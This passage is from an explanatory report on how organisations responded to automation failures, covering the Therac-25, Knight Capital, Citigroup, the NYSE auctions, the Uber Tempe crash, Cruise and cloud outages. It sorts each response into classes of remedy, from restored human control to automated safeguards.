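|---|---|
| Manual operation restored | None |
| Human approval or supervision added | A signal showing the turntable's position, for operators to monitor; a foot switch that the operator must hold down while certain parts move |
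| Procedural remedy | Clearer error messages, with dose-rate messages highlighted; corrected manuals |
| Automated safeguard | A hardware circuit that stops the beam after one dangerous pulse; a software version of the same; an interlock to ensure that the target and filter are in place for X-rays; a block on the beam when the turntable is in the mirror position or between positions; better monitoring of the turntable; a full shutdown after any dose-related interruption; disabled editing keys |
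| Withdrawal of the system | None, apart from the temporary halt to routine use |

The plan also corrected the two known faults and made 23 other software changes. Some of these added software interlocks. Others were repairs, which fit none of the five classes because they do not change the division of work between people and machine.

Two measures, a foot switch and a position signal, gave operators a new role. The foot switch prevented unwanted movement of the machine, so it had little to do with overdoses. The position signal was more relevant because it gave operators a reading from a separate sensor, but the plan did not depend on them looking at it. Operators had previously been able to resume treatment after many dose-related interruptions by pressing one key. The plan removed that option and required them to re-enter every setting.

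During a further safety analysis, an outside consultant inspected the code that spread the electron beam and selected its energy, but could not be highly confident that it was reliable. AECL therefore protected both functions with additional hardware interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Some hospitals had already added their own safeguards. A clinic in Vancouver had installed an interlock, which AECL called redundant, and one in Halifax had installed an extra device to monitor the dose.

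### Why operators did not catch the overdoses

The Therac-25 gave its operators neither an accurate dose reading nor a useful warning. In Tyler, the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The strong beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured radiation, so they gave a low reading. The patient was in a shielded room, and that day the video link was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

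*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, shows how little attention operators would have paid to such a message. The operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes. At one clinic, a therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that most messages had nothing to do with safety, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Bainbridge worried about people who watch a machine on which hardly anything happens, whereas Therac-25 operators saw frequent malfunctions, almost all of them harmless.

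The first burst lasted a fraction of a second, too short for any operator to interrupt. The machine in Tyler then paused until someone pressed a key, and the operator pressed it as usual. The beam struck the patient again as the patient was getting up to find help. The pause was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but the operator in charge of it had been given the wrong information.

People judged the machine's problems much better when they had days instead of seconds. Leveson and Turner credit its users with finding the problems and forcing a slow manufacturer to respond. Hager's investigation showed good human judgement, and it led to better hardware and software rather than a larger role for operators.

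The comparison with the Therac-20 is strong evidence that independent hardware could have prevented the Tyler deaths. But one famous case cannot show how often other owners respond in the same way, and a radiation beam is unusually ill-suited to manual control. Leveson also notes in *Medical Devices*, her later retelling, that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and managed its software.

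### Radiotherapy after the Therac-25

Hardware interlocks can also fail, so someone or something has to check that they still work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* describes a later accident in which a blown fuse disrupted an accelerator's beam-monitoring system. The dose rate rose while the display showed a lower rate than normal, and nothing stopped the machine because a diode in the interlock chain was broken. Two patients reported a burning sensation, but staff discovered the problem only when a physicist measured the dose after the day's last treatment. This was apparently the accident in Poland that the agency analysed in *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Bialystok* (2004), which affected five patients.

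The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for medical accelerators, IEC (1998), covered fault detection, interlocks and stopping the radiation. The current edition, IEC (2020), applies to machines of 1 to 50 million electronvolts, which would include the Therac-25, and requires tests of the design and tests at the hospital.

In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) was nevertheless disappointed by the progress of the previous 30 years, writing that software still often replaced hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power plants. She also described later radiotherapy accidents in which operators could not see or react to error messages but were blamed anyway. In her view, standards can even limit safety efforts, because companies may feel they have done enough once they comply. She does not count how many manufacturers kept or removed their interlocks, but if she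 is right, the lesson AECL learned did not spread far.

Human checks remain important in radiotherapy, particularly before treatment begins. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study in which physicists reviewing treatment plans caught 67% of 113 errors. According to *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist*, most other routine checks catch fewer than half, and it takes seven layers of checks to catch 97%. That figure is plausible, since seven checks that each caught 40% of errors would together miss only about 3% (0.6⁷) if they failed independently.

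Independence also matters for automated checks. Many hospitals use a computer system to store each patient's settings and verify them at the machine. *Errors in radiation oncology* tracked errors from 2001 to 2003 and found that such a system could pass a mistake along. One patient received three treatments at the wrong electron energy before a physicist noticed. In another case, a radiation-measuring diode revealed that a wedge used to shape the beam was at the wrong angle. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) therefore recommends independent checks of the beam's calibration and the calculated dose.

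Even the physicists' review may become more automated. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (2026) calls the physicists' initial check the most effective quality step in radiotherapy. But one professional guideline lists 135 items to check, treatments are growing more complex, and some departments have fewer staff, so the paper proposes using software for part of the work.

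## Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged the firm with lacking controls that could have caught or contained a technician's mistake. Some of these controls were automatic limits and others were rules for staff, but none would have returned trading to people. These details come from the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

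### One server out of eight

Knight's router, a program called SMARS, took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing it for a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. The SEC describes how the fault arose:

1. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that told it to stop once its small orders had filled the customer's order.
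2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for the NYSE programme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work.
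5. On 1 August, the flag switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders however many shares Knight had already traded.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

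Senior staff saw positions building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. The router went on trading while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, the team made the sensible first guess of undoing that day's change and removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then began sending runaway orders too, because the old code was the dangerous part. If customers' orders were spread equally across all eight servers, removing the new code could have sent eight times as many of them to Power Peg.

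Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault. Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

### A technician's slip or missing controls

Feldman, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a published case brief, begins the chain of events with the technician who failed to copy the code, then adds that nobody checked and that Knight had not retested the old function. The SEC also records the technician's omission, but its charges concern what the firm lacked:

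- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or halted the router when it behaved strangely.
- Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block new orders.
- Its main risk monitor, PMON, relied entirely on people watching it. PMON gave no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also lagged when trading was heavy.
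- From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
- Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident.

The account in which the unexplained trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had built up at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight knew how to build an automatic cut-off, since it already had one for certain strategies of one trading group.

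Knight's human monitors were paying attention, unlike the operators Bainbridge worried about. They struggled to work out what the positions meant, using a tool that was slow and inaccurate just when they needed it. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists reliance on human monitoring instead of automated alerts among the failings that led to charges. The regulator therefore thought Knight had depended too much on people for monitoring, though it also wanted staff to have better procedures.

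The SEC's order is weaker evidence about blame than it may seem, because the SEC brought the case under its Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the orders they send to the market. A case under that rule has to identify missing controls, so the SEC could not have used it to punish the technician or to fine Knight simply for letting a program trade. Even so, the charges convincingly explain the loss. Someone will eventually miss a server, and a limit on the router would have greatly reduced the loss when that happened.

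The SEC accepts automated trading and credits it with faster trades and lower costs. It warns, however, that without suitable controls the technology's speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", and it calls for risk management to keep pace.

### A mixture of remedies

The measures that the SEC found missing fall into three of the five classes of remedy:

| Class of remedy | Measures the SEC found missing at Knight |
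|---|---|
| Manual operation restored | None |
| Human approval or supervision added | Error emails built into the monitoring that staff use |
| Procedural remedy | A second technician to check each installation; a rule to retest old code after changing it; guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| Automated safeguard | A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it; a firm-wide capital limit that blocks further orders |
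| Withdrawal of the system | None |

Adding a second technician is a procedural remedy, because that person would check a colleague's installation but have no say over the trades. The SEC says this "simple double-check" could have prevented the event. That is probably right, but it would have helped only with installation mistakes. A check on the router's output would also have protected against a bug in correctly installed software, just as the Therac-25's new circuits worked without anyone finding the bad line of code.

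Knight had already tried narrower remedies. In October 2011, staff left test data in place after a weekend exercise, and on Monday morning a different system used it to offer prices to the market, losing Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. These changes were reasonable for that system, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Ten months later, one of them did, and the loss was about 60 times as large.

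The settlement was meant to prevent another narrow fix. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, routed orders, responded to incidents and linked capital limits to its trading systems. It also had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree on alternatives. By then investors had saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it had a new owner after merging with another trading firm, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* recounts.

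### The rules for the whole market

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight failed. The SEC explained its reasons for the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). One concern was "naked" access, in which a broker lets customers send orders under its name without any checks beforehand. By one estimate, this accounted for 38% of trading volume in US shares. The rule ended the practice by requiring brokers to apply their controls before an order reaches the market.

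The SEC gave an example to show why later checks were inadequate. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the problem takes two minutes to detect, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Even a person who reacted quickly enough to stop it in two minutes would be far too late to prevent those orders.

Knight's failure also shows that a rule can achieve little if a firm wrongly believes it has complied. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they were good enough. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had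 "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice.

Limits on price movements followed an earlier scare on 6 May 2010, when American markets fell by more than 5% in minutes and soon recovered. The SEC, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body introduced circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far. The breakers also proved useful against human mistakes. Within months, they paused trading in shares of the Washington Post Company and Progress Energy after order-entry errors caused price swings.

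A later scheme, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses. Such limits protect the market better than the firm that made the mistake, because a firm can build up a ruinous position in a stock without moving its price enough to trigger a pause.

An exchange can use a kill switch to cut off one firm without stopping trading for everyone else. In a case like Knight's, a switch triggered by a preset limit could act within seconds. If the exchange had to wait for the firm to call, the switch would have depended on Knight's staff deciding to stop trading, which took them 45 minutes.

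The SEC proposed Regulation SCI in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading systems to have written policies for keeping their technology reliable and monitoring it for problems. WilmerHale noted that several findings against Knight resembled requirements in the proposal, although the proposal would not have covered brokers in general. Much of Regulation SCI is procedural, whereas the Market Access Rule and the price limits rely more on automatic blocks.

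### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Two later failures began with mistakes by people, so regulators could more easily have blamed the operators. In the first, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

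The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the screen helped to hide the error. The trader checked one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because a data feed was unavailable, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked close enough to the expected figure. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". That box was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and it failed even though it showed the correct total.

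Automatic controls stopped most of the basket:

| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader created it by mistake | $444 billion |
| Limits that traders could not override blocked part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading program rejected some orders on arrival | $7 billion |
| Other automatic controls suspended orders during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold shares before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

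The people whose job was to monitor trading did much worse. The usual team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. As the mistaken orders pushed shares down, these colleagues phoned other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and it sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trading had stopped. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking regulator, adds that the trader discovered the error while checking that a junior colleague had booked a different trade correctly. The person who caused the failure therefore also caught it, about 15 minutes later and partly by luck, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

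The Prudential Regulation Authority calls the trader's input the "immediate cause", but both regulators fined the firm for failings in its controls. The fines totalled £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England. The regulators mainly criticised the firm for having no control that automatically blocked a basket based on its total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to the European desk.

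Citigroup added or tightened four automatic limits within 11 days. One cancels any basket worth more than $4 billion, which is still almost 70 times the trade the trader intended, so other limits or a person would have to catch a smaller error. Another suspends trading in a stock once its price has moved by 5%. Citigroup had used that threshold before, but raised it to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review it again until after the failure. Automated safeguards can weaken over time, as human attention can, although this one weakened because someone changed a setting.

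Citigroup had given people a larger role after an earlier incident. In May 2018, its staff bought 2 million shares for a client with no limit on the price, while the matching order to sell went unnoticed. This cost the firm $2.7 million. Citigroup told the regulator that traders would now need a senior manager's approval to place orders with no price limit. It also improved the software's checks on order size and promised to train its desks to communicate better. Its immediate response to the later, much larger failure was to tighten automatic limits.

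### The auctions that never happened

The New York Stock Exchange normally starts each stock's trading day with an auction that sets an opening price. On 24 January 2023, it failed to hold auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The Stack reported that the exchange first blamed a "systems issue" and later a manual error. ThinkAdvisor's *NYSE Mayhem Traced to a Staffer 700 Miles Away* (2023) attributed the disruption to one employee.

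The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) contains two mistakes by staff, but also a long technical chain that turned them into a market-wide problem:

1. On the evening before, staff used the exchange's backup system during maintenance. They then meant to shut it down, but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off.
2. An automatic check on the backup failed. Staff thought this was only because the maintenance was incomplete, and they marked the check as passed without investigating fully or asking a supervisor.
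3. Overnight, the backup sent out empty quotes for the 2,824 securities, with a price and quantity of zero.
4. Staff discovered that both systems were running, shut down the backup and restarted the main system. But another program had stored the empty quotes and passed the information on again.
5. The main system treated any earlier quote as proof that an auction had taken place. At 9:30 it skipped the auctions and began ordinary trading.

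The automatic price limits gave only partial protection, because the opening trade in a stock normally sets its first limits of the day. Without auctions, some opening trades were priced far from the rest of the market, so the limits based on them were wrong too. Trading paused in 84 stocks. At 9:48 the exchange announced that everything was normal, and staff discovered the missing auctions only at about 10:09, while investigating the pauses. The exchange and its members eventually undid more than 4,000 trades.

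In March 2026, the SEC fined the exchange $9 million. It charged the exchange with breaking its own rule on auctions and with having no written procedure under Regulation SCI for monitoring whether auctions had taken place. As with Knight, the SEC recorded individual staff members' mistakes but penalised the organisation for what it had failed to put in place.

By then the exchange had reprogrammed its main system to keep its own record of auctions, added an automatic check that the backup was off, and begun monitoring whether each auction had run. It also required a second person's approval before staff could mark a failed check as passed. This requirement is a gate, because the check stays failed if the second person does nothing. But the second person is approving another person's decision, and the requirement makes the automatic check harder to overrule.

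Citigroup's rule on orders with no price limit and the exchange's second approval both put a person where decisions are fairly rare and there is some time to think. The exchange's check, for example, failed at about 11 pm, more than ten hours before trading began. Knight's router was making about 1,500 trades a second, and supervisors could not have approved each one without making the business much slower.

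## The 2018 Uber test fatality in Tempe and the human safety driver

A person usually has a few seconds to step in when a self-driving car makes a mistake, unlike with Knight's router. Companies testing these cars on public roads have usually relied on a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over if the system fails. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. In response, Uber put a second person in its cars and strengthened their automatic braking.

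### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
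|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
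| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, directly in the car's path; a one-second delay on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
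| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over, at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the system could not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict a path, it mostly predicted that she would continue along the adjacent lane. The system was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

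Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver received no warning during that second. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But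 Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer just before the crash, but its records showed no such activity. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road.

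### How Uber came to rely on one person

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' self-driving subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

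A second person might have helped a lot. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away only about 12% of the time. Colleagues do affect each other's attention, and each may leave the watching to the other. But a colleague might also have kept the driver from being distracted, because few people would stream a television show with a colleague in the next seat. The NTSB thought a second person could spot hazards and remind the driver of their responsibilities.

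Uber also had cameras pointing at its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

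Bainbridge's worry about people who monitor reliable machines applies to Vasquez and may also apply to her managers. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that Uber had dropped the dedicated observer partly because everything was going so well. He called this "automation complacency", a term researchers normally apply to the person watching the machine.

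### One probable cause and five contributing factors

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system, because her phone had distracted her. It then listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its safety drivers
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency
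- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing

The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no manager responsible solely for safety.

As in many of the reports that Holloway and Johnson counted, the probable cause alone suggests human error, but four items on the full list concern organisations and two concern individuals. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised the company's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

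Visual Expert, a commentary site, finds the choice of probable cause highly surprising, given that the NTSB itself accepted that people monitor automation badly. The objection has some force, since the NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" and called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. If such distraction is typical, Uber, which relied on drivers staying attentive, seems at least as good a candidate for the main cause. However, streaming a show is a more deliberate lapse than letting one's mind wander, and Uber had forbidden it. The NTSB's findings support blaming both, and it is hard to see why they make the driver the main cause and the company a secondary one.

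The NTSB accepted that an experimental system would make mistakes, and it did not object to Uber's use of automated driving. It criticised Uber for removing protections against those mistakes, including the second operator in the car and Volvo's automatic braking. The SEC took a similar view of Knight Capital.

### The prosecution

Prosecutors treated the company and the driver very differently. Those in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain her reasoning. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen.

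Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer told the court that the state government, Uber and Herzberg shared responsibility with Vasquez, according to 12News. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

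*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road throughout the trip, and the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds depended on that. It is harder to say whether anyone could do this job reliably, shift after shift.

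The outcome resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone" and fits the experiments on blame in shared-control cars. But criminal law usually makes it easier to convict a person for a specific act than a company for a series of poor decisions, so the prosecution is weak evidence that Uber gained legal protection simply by having a human at the wheel.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing its driving system on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber then closed its Arizona programme. When its cars first returned to public roads elsewhere, people drove them, according to a headline on GearBrain's *Uber not criminally liable for self-driving car death, say Arizona prosecutors*. Uber resumed self-driving tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with changes in all five classes of remedy.

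| Class of remedy | Uber's response |
|---|---|
| Manual operation restored | People drove the cars for a time |
| Human approval or supervision added | A second person in the front passenger seat, who also watched the road |
| Procedural remedy | At least three weeks of new training; stricter phone and drug-testing policies; a four-hour limit at the wheel; a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away and sent a report to a supervisor |
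| Automated safeguard | Volvo's emergency braking left on; no delay before Uber's own emergency braking, which would now also brake hard just to soften an impact |
| Withdrawal of the system | Permanent in Arizona; elsewhere, a nine-month halt followed by tests only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph |

The camera counts as a procedural remedy because it could only warn. Uber also made repairs that fit none of the classes. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

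Uber therefore restored human control and added automated safeguards at the same time. Uber said that removing the braking delay did not increase false alarms, but by then its cars were travelling at no more than 25 mph. The Volvo's braking is perhaps the most convincing safeguard because, like the Therac-20's protective circuits, it did not depend on the software that had failed.

The practice of putting a second person in the test car also spread beyond Uber. In July 2018, Pennsylvania issued guidance that asked companies testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the front seat or give a single safety driver enhanced training. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. By November 2019, every company testing self-driving cars in Pennsylvania used two people, even though applying for a permit was voluntary. Arizona still let other developers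 test as Uber had at the time of the crash.

It is harder to tell how long Uber's changes lasted, because the company agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. Aurora concentrated on trucks, and in spring 2025 it began carrying freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, but said the observer would not drive. The second person in Uber's cars was in any case a measure for testing, and the tests were meant to produce a vehicle that needed no driver.

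### Adding people and removing them

Years before the Tempe crash, Google had responded differently to inattentive drivers, by deciding to develop a car that would never need its occupant to take over. In 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, after telling them to watch the road at all times and warning that cameras would record them. In its October 2015 report on the project, Google described an employee who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told Reuters in 2017 that the cameras had also filmed people napping and putting on make-up.

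The NTSB and Google agreed that people are bad at watching a car drive itself. They reached opposite remedies because the NTSB was considering a prototype under test, while Google was choosing what kind of product to build. Uber's prototype could not reliably recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, so even an unreliable human monitor made it safer, and a second would probably have made it safer still. But if a car can handle every situation it is likely to meet, a monitor who rarely pays attention adds little safety, and a design that relies on that monitor may be more dangerous than one that does not.

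The argument for removing people therefore depends on evidence that the car can drive safely alone. Much of that evidence has to come from tests on real roads, and those tests need safety drivers until the car is good enough. By January 2019, California had approved 62 companies to test with a safety driver and only Waymo to test without one. Removing the driver also saves a company wages, which gives it a reason to accept the evidence a little too early.

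Tesla kept the driver and tightened the automatic checks on the driver's attention. Its Autopilot software can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. In December 2023, under pressure from the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers from using the automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The warnings are a procedural remedy and the suspension is an automated safeguard, so neither restored human control. In April 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had received the update.

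### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Cruise had removed the safety drivers from some of its cars by 2 October 2023, when one of these driverless cars seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have realised that she might be under the car and kept it stopped.

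California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because regulators said the company had not told them everything about the crash. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and updated the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after such a collision. It returned to the roads in 2024 with people driving, then let the cars drive themselves with safety drivers at the wheel. General Motors ended the robotaxi project that December, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, so nobody knows how long the safety drivers would have stayed.

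A car with no driver may still depend on people elsewhere. In November 2023, CNBC reported that Cruise had employed roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. By early 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers in several American cities without drivers. Its chief safety officer told a US Senate hearing that February that remote staff gave the cars guidance but did not drive them. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, and Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that some rides no longer had one.

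Remote assistance avoids much of the problem that Bainbridge described, because the assistant responds to a car's request instead of watching an uneventful road for hours. But it works only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's system kept reclassifying Herzberg without alerting the safety driver, and Cruise's car misclassified its collision and moved off on its own.

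## Cloud outages and what their postmortems changed

Cloud services rent out storage and computing power over the internet, and much of their operation is automated. After a serious outage, the company often publishes a postmortem, its own account of what went wrong and what it will change. In the four outages below, engineers did much of the repair by hand, in two cases after switching off some of the automation. Amazon and Cloudflare then mostly added limits and checks to their software, while Facebook promised more testing and drills. None of the companies announced that people would permanently take over an automated task.

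### Why postmortems focus on the tool

Many software companies write "blameless" postmortems, which focus on how the system allowed a mistake instead of who made it. John Allspaw, an engineer, described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012. On his blog, Kitchen Soap (2013), he lists the traditional responses to a mistake: fire the person, keep them away from the dangerous parts, or train them more. He connects these responses to what Dekker calls the Bad Apple Theory. Etsy (2016) later published a guide for the people who lead its postmortem meetings.

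In *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on running reliable systems, Google traces the convention of blameless postmortems to healthcare and avionics. Its reasoning is that "you can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". In a workbook chapter with the same title, Google adds that in its experience blameless postmortems lead to more reliable systems, which may be true but is the company's opinion of its own method.

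The convention makes retraining a less likely remedy, but it leaves open whether a faulty tool should get another automatic check or a person to approve its actions. Allspaw observes in *A Mature Role for Automation* (Kitchen Soap) that many postmortems recommend more automation to prevent a repeat. He was well placed to notice this, but he is giving his impression and did not count cases.

### Two outages that began with a command

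Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the Simple Storage Service (S3), which stores files for other companies' websites and apps. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how S3 failed in northern Virginia on 28 February 2017. The billing system was running slowly, so an employee tried to remove a few of the servers it used. The employee followed an established playbook but entered one input wrongly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

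Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers. One tracked the location of every file in the region, and the other allocated space for new files. Both needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, and it took more than four hours to recover.

After its 2017 cloud outage, Amazon faulted a tool that "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", while King (2017) wrote in Fortune's *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* that a typo was all it took to bring down the internet. Amazon made the tool remove servers more slowly and blocked any removal that would leave part of the service below its minimum capacity.

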